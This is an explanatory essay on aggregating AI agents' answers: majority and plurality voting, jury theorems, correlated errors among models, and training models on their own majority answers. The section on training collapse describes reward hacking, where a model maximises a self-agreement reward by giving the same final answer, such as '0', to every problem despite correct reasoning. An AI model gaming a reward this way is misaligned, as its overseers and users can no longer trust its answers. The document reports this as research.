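# Combining the judgements of AI agents: social choice theory and whether consensus finds the truth

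## AI panels, votes and the meaning of consensus

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and writes new text in reply to a request. Users often ask several models the same question, or ask one model several times, and combine the answers. They hope, as people have long hoped of committees, that several fallible judges may do better together than any of them would alone.

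An *AI agent* is a language model, or one run of it, that returns a judgement for someone to combine with others. The judgement can be as short as "B" on a multiple-choice test or as long as a market report. One model can supply many agents because it chooses its words partly at random, so running it again on the same question may give a different answer. A *panel* is a set of agents that all receive the same question, whether they are different models or repeated runs of one. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns the agents' judgements into one collective judgement.

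The most familiar rule is the majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a sum in which each yes counts as 1 and each no as −1. The answer is yes if the total is above zero, no if it is below, and a tie if it is exactly zero. A weighted majority multiplies each vote by some number before adding. A dictatorship always returns the vote of one member chosen in advance. Three agents with a yes-or-no question can produce eight patterns of votes, and a rule may answer each pattern with yes, no or a tie, so even this small panel has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. Most of them are silly, but whoever runs the panel has to pick one and needs a reason for the choice.

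### Five ways to combine answers

In the simplest method, *self-consistency*, the user runs one model many times on the same question and keeps the *modal answer*, the one that comes up most often. This works only where the user can tell whether two answers are the same, as with a number or a multiple-choice letter. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) formally describes the standard set-up, in which each agent returns its reasoning and a final answer. The vote ignores the reasoning, so an answer reached nine times by the same bad argument beats a different answer reached once by a good one.

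A user can instead put the question to different models and count their answers in the same way. This takes more effort, but models from different developers may make different mistakes. Tillmann (2025) cautions in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* that the members of a mixed panel may have mismatched abilities. A plain count gives the weakest model's answer the same weight as the strongest's.

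Agents on a panel of model judges score or rank work that somebody else has produced, such as an essay or a set of candidate answers, instead of answering the question themselves. The rule then combines their scores. A judge can also replace a vote by choosing among the candidates directly. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) presents this as a trade-off for the designer, who can pay for a judge to pick from a few candidates or spend the money on more candidates and let the majority decide.

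*Deliberation* is any procedure in which agents see one another's answers or reasons before giving a final answer. Discussion usually runs for several rounds, and Tillmann found that most systems end it with a majority vote, a judge or consensus. Tillmann counts as consensus any case in which no agent disagrees with a proposed solution, though explicit agreement from all of them is better, since an agent that raises no objection may have checked the solution or may have had nothing to add. Almost all the systems also stop after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the agents agree, and Tillmann notes that papers sometimes leave it unclear whether "consensus" means anything more than a majority. Anyone who reads that a panel of models reached consensus should therefore check whether all the agents agreed, none objected, or only a majority agreed.

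In a *synthesis*, one model reads all the answers and writes a new one, without counting votes. It may keep a claim that only one agent made, or drop one that every agent made. The rule it follows isn't written down anywhere, so readers can only compare the new answer with the original ones.

### Panels in commercial products

Some of these methods have reached ordinary office software. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes Council, an early-access feature for Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft's Copilot. Council gives the same request to a model from Anthropic and a model from OpenAI, and each writes a complete report. A separate judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each contributed alone. According to Microsoft, the user keeps both full reports and so can check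 the summary against them.

The AI company xAI sells a less transparent arrangement. Its *Multi Agent* documentation describes a beta version of the Grok model in which 4 or 16 agents discuss a query and a leader agent writes the final answer. By default, the user receives only that answer and a record of the tools the leader used. The other agents' reasoning stays encrypted, so the user cannot tell how many of them dissented.

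A product can also run several models without being a panel in this sense. Copilot's Critique mode, the default in Researcher, has one model write a draft and another review and improve it. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* feature has a root agent divide a task among subagents and then combine their work. No two agents answer the same question in these designs, so there is no agreement to interpret. xAI's agents fall in between. They discuss one query but also specialise in parts of it, such as searching the web or analysing data, so sixteen agents may not give sixteen opinions on any given point.

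### Combining preferences and combining judgements about a fact

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgements, into collective outputs. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the twentieth century. Social choice theorists typically write down conditions that a good rule should meet, then prove which rules, if any, meet them all.

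The theory covers two tasks that can look the same on a ballot. Friends who vote on a restaurant are combining *preferences*. No restaurant is correct independently of what they want, so a good rule treats their wishes fairly. Radiologists who vote on whether a scan shows a tumour are combining *judgements about a fact*, and a good rule usually gets the fact right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) also distinguishes fair procedures from rules that reliably find the correct alternative. The radiologists' question has a *ground truth*, a correct answer that does not depend on what the voters think. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* identifies the existence of such an answer as the main metaphysical assumption in the mathematics of voting on facts.

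The argument for majority rule depends on whether there is a fact to find. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when a voter switches sides. His proof does not address whether the majority is correct. When there is a fact to find, the argument comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a large majority is almost certain to be right if the voters are competent and independent.

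*Competence* is the probability that an agent answers a particular question correctly. Condorcet's theorem assumes this probability is above one half on a yes-or-no question. *Independence* means that, given the question and its true answer, one agent's error does not make another's more likely. Independent agents may still agree nearly all the time. For example, ten careful people who multiply 17 by 23 will all write 391 because each of them gets it right.

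Independent votes do not guarantee a correct majority, as repeated runs of one model show. Once the model and the question are fixed, a mistake in one run does not make a mistake in the next any more likely. Yet if the model gets this yes-or-no question wrong seven times in ten, the majority of a hundred runs will almost certainly be wrong. Dietrich and List (2026) treat the general problem similarly in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. They include shared evidence and any other common cause of the voters' judgements in the description of the situation. This makes independence plausible again, but in some situations the evidence misleads everybody, and competence falls below one half.

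Writers on AI panels sometimes confuse combining preferences with finding the correct answer. In a review, Tillmann treats each agent's solution as its preference and infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal way of deciding exists. The theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet five reasonable conditions at once. But the review is mostly about test problems with a known correct answer. For those, the best rule is the one that is right most often, and it may break one of Arrow's conditions. Some other work in AI does involve combining preferences. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of people who compare a model's responses to train it and disagree about which is better. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, so the choice of rule is itself a value judgement.

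### How AI voters differ from human ones

Social choice theorists mostly had people in mind, although Dietrich and List mention merging AI agents' inputs as one use of their results. AI agents make some of the classical problems worse and others easier.

Anyone can copy an AI agent for free and pay only to run the copies. In xAI's product, the number of agents is a setting, and xAI bills for the text that every agent reads and writes. A vote total therefore means little until one knows the makeup of the panel. If a panel has nine runs of one model and one run each of two others, the first model decides every question on which its own runs agree.

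The agents also share more before the vote than human voters who have read the same newspapers. Models from rival companies learn from much of the same public text, and repeated runs of one model share all their training. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* lists this shared training among the causes of correlated errors, along with the wording of the request and the agents' influence on one another.

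In an election, each citizen has a claim to a vote that counts as much as anyone else's. The *anonymity* condition in May's theorem protects this claim by requiring that the result stay the same if voters exchange ballots. Language models have no such claim, so whoever runs a panel of them can triple the weight of a strong agent, ignore a weak one or let a single agent decide without wronging anyone. If the question is one of fact, only the accuracy of the panel's answer matters.

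The great advantage of an AI panel over a human jury is that it is easy to test. Its operator can give it a thousand questions with known answers and record each agent's competence and the panel's *error correlation*, the degree to which its agents are wrong on the same questions. Theorists have to assume both for human jurors, because nobody can put a jury through a thousand trials in which the guilty party is already known. These measurements apply to real questions only as far as the test questions resemble them, though, and people tend to want a panel most for questions that nobody can answer yet.

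### What the agents return

The rules available for combining answers, and what can go wrong with them, depend on the form of the answers. Dietrich and List sort problems by whether a judgement is yes-or-no or can take many values, and by whether it concerns one issue or several connected ones. AI panels also return rankings and prose, so it helps to distinguish five kinds of output, each subject to a different limit.

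| The agents return | Example | Usual way to merge | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Which of four diagnoses fits the symptoms | Most votes wins | The majority is reliable only if the agents are competent and do not err together |
| A ranking | Five grant proposals in order of merit | Votes on each pair, or points for each place | Majorities can run in a circle, and by Arrow's theorem every rule gives up some reasonable condition |
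| Several linked claims | Was there a contract, did the defendant break it, is the defendant liable | A majority on each claim | The winning claims can contradict one another (the "doctrinal paradox") |
| A number or probability | The chance that a project finishes on time | Mean or median | The merged figure can be worse than the best-informed agent's |
| A piece of writing | A report, a slogan, a research idea | A judge's choice or a synthesis | There is often nothing to count, and typical text has an advantage |

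Different rules require different kinds of answers. Counting votes requires only a list of options. Taking the median, the middle value, requires answers that can be ordered from low to high. Averaging requires a scale on which addition makes sense. If five examiners award an essay A, B, B, C and E, the median grade is B, but to calculate an average someone must first convert the letters into numbers, and the result depends on which numbers they choose. Even counting may not work for free prose, since two reports hardly ever match.

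The person asking the question usually has some choice about the form of the answer. The answer to "Is this bridge safe?" could be a yes, a probability of 93%, separate claims about the steel, the load and the traffic, or a ten-page report. A panel that could easily answer yes or no may contradict itself on the separate claims.

### Three meanings of "lowest common denominator"

People often complain that committees sink to the lowest common denominator. For AI panels, the phrase can mean a shared error, dilution or bland output. These are separate failures, and a measurement that detects one can miss the others.

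A *shared error* is a wrong answer that many agents give for the same reason, so that voting confirms it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* calls it "confabulation consensus" when agents converge on one incorrect answer by similar reasoning. Shared error can be measured by testing whether agents fail the same questions more often than chance would predict, using questions with known answers. If two agents each fail 10% of the questions and their errors are unrelated, both will fail the same question about 1% of the time. If both fail the same 6%, their errors are strongly correlated. The *all-wrong rate* is the share of questions that every agent on the panel gets wrong, and no rule that chooses among the agents' answers can get these questions right. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent agents that would carry the same information as the actual panel. When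 errors are strongly correlated, it can be far below the actual number of agents.

*Dilution* is the loss that occurs when an average mixes a better-informed agent's view with weaker ones. Suppose that one agent has read the relevant file and puts the chance of a delay at 90%, while four others have not read it and answer 50%. The average is 58%. Each answer is reasonable given the information that agent had, but the average loses most of what the informed agent knew. To measure dilution, one compares the panel's score with that of its best member on the same questions. The best member needs to be identified beforehand on a separate set of questions, because the top scorer on any one test comes first partly by luck.

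*Bland output* is text or ideas close to what most models would produce, which a panel prefers because it is typical or because no member objects to it. It need not contain any errors. For example, ten models may all accept a slogan that no customer would remember. There is no ground truth to score blandness against, so measuring it requires comparing the chosen text with what models generally write in reply to the same request, and having readers rate the candidate texts without knowing which one the panel chose. If the panel repeatedly chooses more typical texts over ones these readers prefer, it is selecting for typicality.

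The remedies can also work against each other. Adding models to a panel that differ from its existing members may reduce shared error, but if the new models are less accurate, averaging will further dilute the best member's judgement. Letting the strongest agent decide avoids this dilution but leaves all of that agent's errors in the panel's decisions.

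## When a majority vote finds the right answer

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 assumes that there are two possible answers, one of them correct. It also assumes that the voters are independent and that each voter's competence, p, is above one half. In the simplest version, p is the same for everyone. Under these conditions, a larger panel is more reliable than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to rule out ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

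For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick those k voters out of n. The formula adds the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right. For nine voters with a competence of 0.7, the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes are 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%. The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for one voter.

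The theorem works because chance matters less as the number of voters grows. Among a hundred voters with a competence of 0.7, about seventy will be right, and the number seldom differs from seventy by more than ten or so. The majority would be wrong only if fewer than fifty were right. For the same reason, adding voters makes a correct majority less likely when their competence is below one half. Nine voters with a competence of 0.4 produce a correct majority only about 27% of the time, so any one of them would do better alone.

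### More than two possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, an agent may be right less than half the time and still give the right answer more often than any other. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) extended the theorem to this case using *plurality* voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins even if it gets less than half of them. They proved that if voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, the right answer is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 100% as voters are added.

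In one of their examples, each voter picks the right answer 35% of the time and the four wrong ones 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% of the time. Although each voter is usually wrong, the right answer gets the most votes 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101. Adding voters improves accuracy much more slowly when each voter is only slightly more likely to pick the right answer than a wrong one. If voters choose among three answers with probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%, the right one gets the most votes only 49% of the time, even with 1,001 voters.

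*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that a vote returns the most likely answer. With m possible answers and a gap of γ between the probabilities of the two most likely, K votes return the most likely answer with probability at least 1 − (m − 1) · exp(−Kγ²/2). The bound depends on the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee. The bound applies to the most likely answer whether or not it is correct.

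The spread of an agent's errors can matter more than their number. Suppose that two models are each right 30% of the time on some question. The first spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers, giving each 7% of the time, so a large vote will almost certainly choose the right answer. The second gives one particular wrong answer half the time, so a large vote will almost certainly choose that answer.

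### Why average accuracy is the wrong number to use

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) introduces voting by assuming that each solution is independently right with a probability above one half, and concludes that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as votes are added. This is correct for a single question. But people who test a model usually report its average accuracy over many questions, and that average cannot simply be put into Condorcet's formula, because the questions differ in difficulty and the model's probability of being right may be below one half on some of them.

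Take a test of yes-or-no questions. On 70% of them the model has a competence of 0.9, and on the other 30% it has a competence of 0.3. Its average accuracy is 72%, and Condorcet's formula would turn that into 92% for nine votes. The actual figures are much lower:

| Number of votes | Right on the easier questions | Right on the harder questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 72% |
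| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 74.5% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 72.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Voting can raise accuracy on the easier questions by at most ten percentage points, which adds seven points to overall accuracy. It can lower accuracy on the harder questions by up to thirty points, which takes nine points off the overall figure. As votes are added, the gains come first because a competence of 0.9 is further from one half than a competence of 0.3, so the majority gets close to its limiting accuracy with fewer votes on the easier questions. Three votes are therefore more accurate overall than one, while an unlimited number is less accurate than one.

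Voting affects other mixtures of questions differently. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs five cases in which a single vote is right exactly 75% of the time. As the number of votes increases, accuracy can stay the same, fall, rise, or fall and then recover. For example, voting moves a model with a competence of 0.75 on every question towards 100% accuracy, but it has no effect on the score of a model that always answers the same three quarters of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong.

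Asking each test question twice gives a little more information, because one can count how often both answers are right. In the example above, this happens 59.4% of the time. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives the range of long-run voting results that fit such a pair of figures. For 72% and 59.4%, the range is about 47% to 97%. Finding out whether voting will help therefore requires running the model many times on each test question and examining the results for each question separately.

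### Where repeated votes end up

The table's last row is a case of a general result. Take one model with fixed settings and one question. Every run draws its answer from the same set of probabilities, so as the runs accumulate, each answer's share of the votes settles at its own probability and the likeliest answer wins. This is the model's modal answer. If it is correct, the vote's accuracy on that question tends to 100%, and if it is wrong, to zero. Over a whole test, the accuracy of the vote therefore converges on the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. (Exact ties for first place are an exception. In a two-option vote they count as half.)

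More runs can't raise the vote above this limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove this in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* and measure how well the result describes real models. They ran 13 models with downloadable weights on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, using panels of up to 30 runs of the same model. They estimated each model's answer probabilities on each question from its answers, and used them to predict each panel's score. Across 650 combinations of model, test and panel size, the predictions were off by an average of 0.48 percentage points.

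Increasing the panel from 2 runs to 30 added only 0.3 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, and 1.3 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, a single run was right 34.3% of the time, while at least one of 30 runs was right on 54.4% of the questions. Voting could not pick out these right answers because a wrong answer was more common on many of the questions.

However, these results come from an unusual set-up in which the prompts told the models to give the final answer first and explain it afterwards. Two of the 13 models reasoned before answering anyway, and voting among 30 runs raised their scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points over a single run. For the other eleven, voting changed scores by at most 1.0 point in either direction. All the models were also fairly small, with at most 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The effect's size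 may well differ for larger models, but the limit still applies to them because it follows from the arithmetic of repeated sampling.

For questions with two possible outcomes, Fortuna and Bertalanič also derive a limit on how much voting can change accuracy. If a model's average accuracy is a, the vote's limiting accuracy differs from a by at most 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ), where ρ measures how strongly two runs on the same question tend to be right or wrong together across the test. It is high when a model nearly always succeeds on some questions and nearly always fails on others. In their experiments ρ averaged 0.78, so for a model that is right half the time, voting could add or remove at most 11 percentage points. The changes they observed were much smaller.

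Making the model's choice of words more random did not overcome the limit when Fortuna and Bertalanič tried it with one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The right answer turned up at least once on more questions, but the accuracy of the vote stayed the same because the extra variety was in the wrong answers.

### Self-consistency since 2022

Self-consistency has included reasoning before the answer since Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), when prompting a model to write out its steps was still new. Correct solutions to a problem all end in the same answer, whereas wrong ones can go wrong at different steps and end in different answers. Voting over the solutions improved four models' accuracy on arithmetic and common-sense reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 solutions, since the gains usually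 level off quickly.

Later data support both the benefit of voting and its levelling off. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) reanalysed large public records of models' repeated attempts at the same problems. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 77% of the time on a single attempt and levelled off at 87% with voting. On MATH-500, voting raised the accuracy of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, from about 27% to 45% by about 64 attempts, and further attempts, up to 256, hardly changed the result. All 256 attempts were wrong on 12% of the problems, while the vote was wrong on 55%.

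The small model's results also show how much the many-option theorem matters in practice. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so a vote requiring a true majority would have solved only about 20%. Plurality voting solved 45%. On more than half of the problems plurality voting solved, the model was usually wrong, but its wrong answers were scattered.

Voting helps less when a model is nearly always right. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one solution, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, at about fifteen times the cost. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from twenty solutions, which amounts to one of the 250 questions Loo used.

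Loo concludes that voting is now wasteful as a default, which seems right for questions that a model answers reliably. But raising Pro's accuracy from 98% to 99.6% removes four in five of its remaining errors, and three solutions were enough to remove more than half. This could be worth paying for where a mistake is expensive. Loo also reports that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 solutions, and suggests that extra solutions add noise. However, this experiment used another model to choose the final answer instead of counting votes, so the decline may reflect that model's mistakes or the small sample.

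A user who does vote can save most of the cost by stopping once the answers converge. Loo cites earlier work on one such method, Adaptive-Consistency, which used up to 7.9 times fewer solutions and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. If the most common answer is wrong, stopping early still returns a wrong answer, only sooner.

### Training a model on its own majority answer

Since a vote is often better than a single answer, developers have tried to train models to give the winning answer directly. They use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards some of a model's answers and adjusts the model to make those answers more likely. On mathematics problems, a program normally sets the reward by comparing the model's answer with a known solution. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the known solution with the model's own majority answer.

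For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the label. A program then gives each of 32 of these solutions a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it does not. After the model is adjusted, the process repeats with new solutions and labels. The training problems are the test problems without their answers.

Scores rose sharply in most cases. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four tests. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 26.8% to 35.0%. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on the AIME.

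Training a model with a majority reward can make it more accurate than its original majority vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, this reward drives the probability of the model's modal answer to 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. If this were the only effect, the trained model would end up about as accurate as the original model's vote. Yet on AMC, another set of competition problems, a trained model's single answers beat the original model's vote by more than 20 points. Some of what the model learns on one question must therefore carry over to others and change their modal answers. Zuo and colleagues also found that training on one test improved scores on the others.

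They offer another reason why training can survive wrong labels, which is that most of the rewards can be accurate even when the label is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten solutions give 7 three times, 12 once and six other numbers once each. The label is then 7, so the three solutions that give 7 are wrongly rewarded and the one that gives 12 wrongly receives nothing. The other six are also wrong and correctly receive nothing, so six of the ten rewards are accurate. On AIME, only 37% of the labels were initially right, but 92% of the rewards were. However, accurate rewards would not by themselves lead the model to 12 in the example, because the only answer rewarded is 7.

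It is also unclear how much of the improvement is in mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, its score rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its solutions shrank from about 2,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 620. Because the model started so low on easy problems, it may partly have been learning to finish its answers and present them properly. On the hardest level, the score rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%. The researchers attribute this to the model lacking the prior knowledge that useful votes depend on.

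### When the training collapses

Longer training on more problems can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three collections of mathematics problems, and tested it on other problems. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the correct answers. With two of the collections, its best score also roughly matched that model's. With DAPO, a harder collection of some 17,000 problems, its score peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while training on correct answers continued to help.

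The reward kept rising as the accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem. Always giving the same answer maximizes the reward, because the training rewards the model for agreeing with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a clear case with science questions, including one about a sugar solution of a given strength and another about the maximum speed of a wheel. The model worked out the correct result for both in its reasoning, but gave "0" as its final answer and received the full reward each time.

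A collapsed model will produce unanimous panels, and a model trained slightly too long may do the same. The runs of such models agree because training rewarded agreement, so their unanimity is not evidence that the answer is right.

Collapse seems less likely when the set of training problems is small. Shafayat and colleagues saw none when they trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They conjecture that the model soon settles on one answer per problem. Once all its solutions agree, they earn the same reward, so the model has no incentive to change further. A large collection keeps supplying new problems on which the solutions disagree, and the easiest way to make them agree may be to give the same answer to every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise finds early success followed by collapse, and reports that small datasets prevent the collapse.

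Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. They held back 1% of the problems, with their correct answers, to detect the peak and stop training there. They also used fixed labels from the original model, which made training much more stable and gave comparable results. Training only on the easiest third of the problems held off the collapse through three passes over the data. This third remedy needs no correct answers, since the share of votes for the winning answer can be used to identify easy problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds rephrased questions to the training, which stayed stable in experiments where plain majority rewards led to a sharp decline.

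None of this guarantees that the labels are correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons a label can be wrong. The sample may be too small to reveal the answer the model is most likely to give, which more solutions can fix. That answer may also be wrong itself, and more data won't necessarily reduce this error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. It also describes how rewarding a wrong answer makes it more frequent in the next round of votes. It proposes checking solutions with external tools and giving the verified ones more weight.

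Researchers still disagree about when training without correct answers works, according to the review of earlier studies in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). Some gains may come from test problems the model had already seen, or from rewards that have little to do with correctness. The evidence so far favours short training on problems where the model's most common answer is usually right. The votes alone cannot show whether it is, so a developer needs some correct answers or an outside check.

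## Choosing the agents and measuring the errors they share

Repeated votes from one model converge on the answer it gives most often. Adding different models to the panel can improve on this, but only if they get different questions wrong. Software engineers faced the same problem when some proposed having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written to one specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, even though the students had worked separately.

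### Testing a panel before relying on it

To measure shared errors, the operator needs a few hundred questions that resemble the real ones and have trusted answers. Each agent answers every question alone, and the operator keeps all the answers. The operator can then calculate how accurate each agent and the vote are, how often each pair of agents fails together, and how often all the agents fail on the same question. The operator should also compare the vote with the best single agent, choosing that agent by its accuracy on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other half.

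Agents can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses two measures. *Joint failure* is the share of questions that both models get wrong, out of those that at least one gets wrong. *Error agreement* is the share of the questions both get wrong on which their wrong answers match. Two wrong agents always agree on a yes-or-no question, but with more options their wrong answers may differ, so the right answer can still win the vote.

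The answer key needs checking as well, starting with the questions where the most models agree on an answer it marks wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) covers 37 models and more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 160 of which no model answered correctly. On seven questions, 36 or 37 of the models chose the same "wrong" option. For six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

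### The effective number of votes

The usual measure of error correlation compares how often two agents fail together with how often they would do so by chance. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share b of the questions, it is:

r = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

The result is 0 if they fail together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. For two agents that each fail 10% of the questions and both fail the same 6%, the result is (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56.

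For a panel of k agents, the average of r over all pairs gives the effective number of votes:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the panel's votes. As votes are added, the variance of their average keeps falling if they are independent but levels off if they are correlated. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so a thousand interviews can be only as informative as a few hundred independent ones.

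For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation would hardly help, since the result cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. This number measures how much of the panel is redundant, but not the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on the judges' competence and on how errors combine across three or more of them.

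### Nine judges and about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took 1,000 of these pairs from each of two collections, MNLI and SNLI. Kohli also used a third collection, AlphaNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. For each item, 100 people had already given answers, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

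Kohli simulated a panel of the same judges with unrelated errors to measure how much the correlation reduced the panel's accuracy. The simulation used each judge's record of mistakes, such as how often it answered "contradiction" when the right answer was "neither". Kohli kept separate records for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot, so that the simulated judges also did worse on contested items. The simulation drew each judge's votes independently, 10,000 times per item. Kohli repeated the analysis on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses.

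| Test | Best judge alone | Vote of nine | Simulated independent vote | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the three sentence tests, the real vote scored 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points below the simulated one. It beat the best judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Kohli picked the best judge using the same items, which slightly overstates that judge's accuracy, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 items.

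The judges tended to make errors on the same items. On MNLI, all nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The nine judges agreed on a single answer for 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Changing the wording of the request, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers made almost no difference to the effective number of votes.

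The size of the shortfall depends on how well the simulation captures difficulty. With three levels of difficulty, an item that misleads every model but few people counts as easy, so the simulated judges do well on it. When Kohli used ten levels instead of three, the share of the MNLI gap explained by difficulty rose from 6.8% to 13.5%. A measure based on how hard the models find each item might explain more. Comparing the real vote with the best judge doesn't require a measure of difficulty, so it is the safer guide for choosing a panel.

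### When the correct answer is what most people said

Kohli's standard is itself a vote among people, and a close one on some items. If 45 people say that one sentence follows from another, 15 say that it contradicts the other and 40 say that it does neither, a judge that answers "neither" is wrong by this standard but agrees with 40 people. Of the 51 items on which every judge failed, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the people chose the "correct" answer. Some of what Kohli counts as shared error may therefore be a shared reading of an ambiguous sentence.

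The human standard doesn't explain the whole result, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, they had 1.99.

Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these tests, about twice as many as the models. This comparison is doubtful because the estimate treats people's answers as independent draws from the overall distribution of human answers, then scores them against the majority of those same answers. An error that most people share would therefore be counted as the correct answer.

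### The error that remains with unlimited votes

Correlation also limits what a majority can achieve as its size grows without end. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive this limit from a simple model. On each question, every agent has a hidden score:

Z = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · ε

W is a factor shared by all agents on that question, and might stand for a misleading phrase. The term ε is random variation specific to each agent. Both follow the standard bell curve. An agent answers wrongly when its score passes a cutoff, which Li and Hai set so that the agent is right with probability p overall. The *latent correlation* ρ is the correlation between two agents' hidden scores.

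As votes accumulate, the agents' individual luck cancels out but W remains. If W leaves each agent with more than an even chance of being right on a question, an unlimited majority gets it right. If W pushes that chance below one half, the majority gets it wrong. The error rate of the unlimited majority is therefore the probability that W is large enough to do this:

error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

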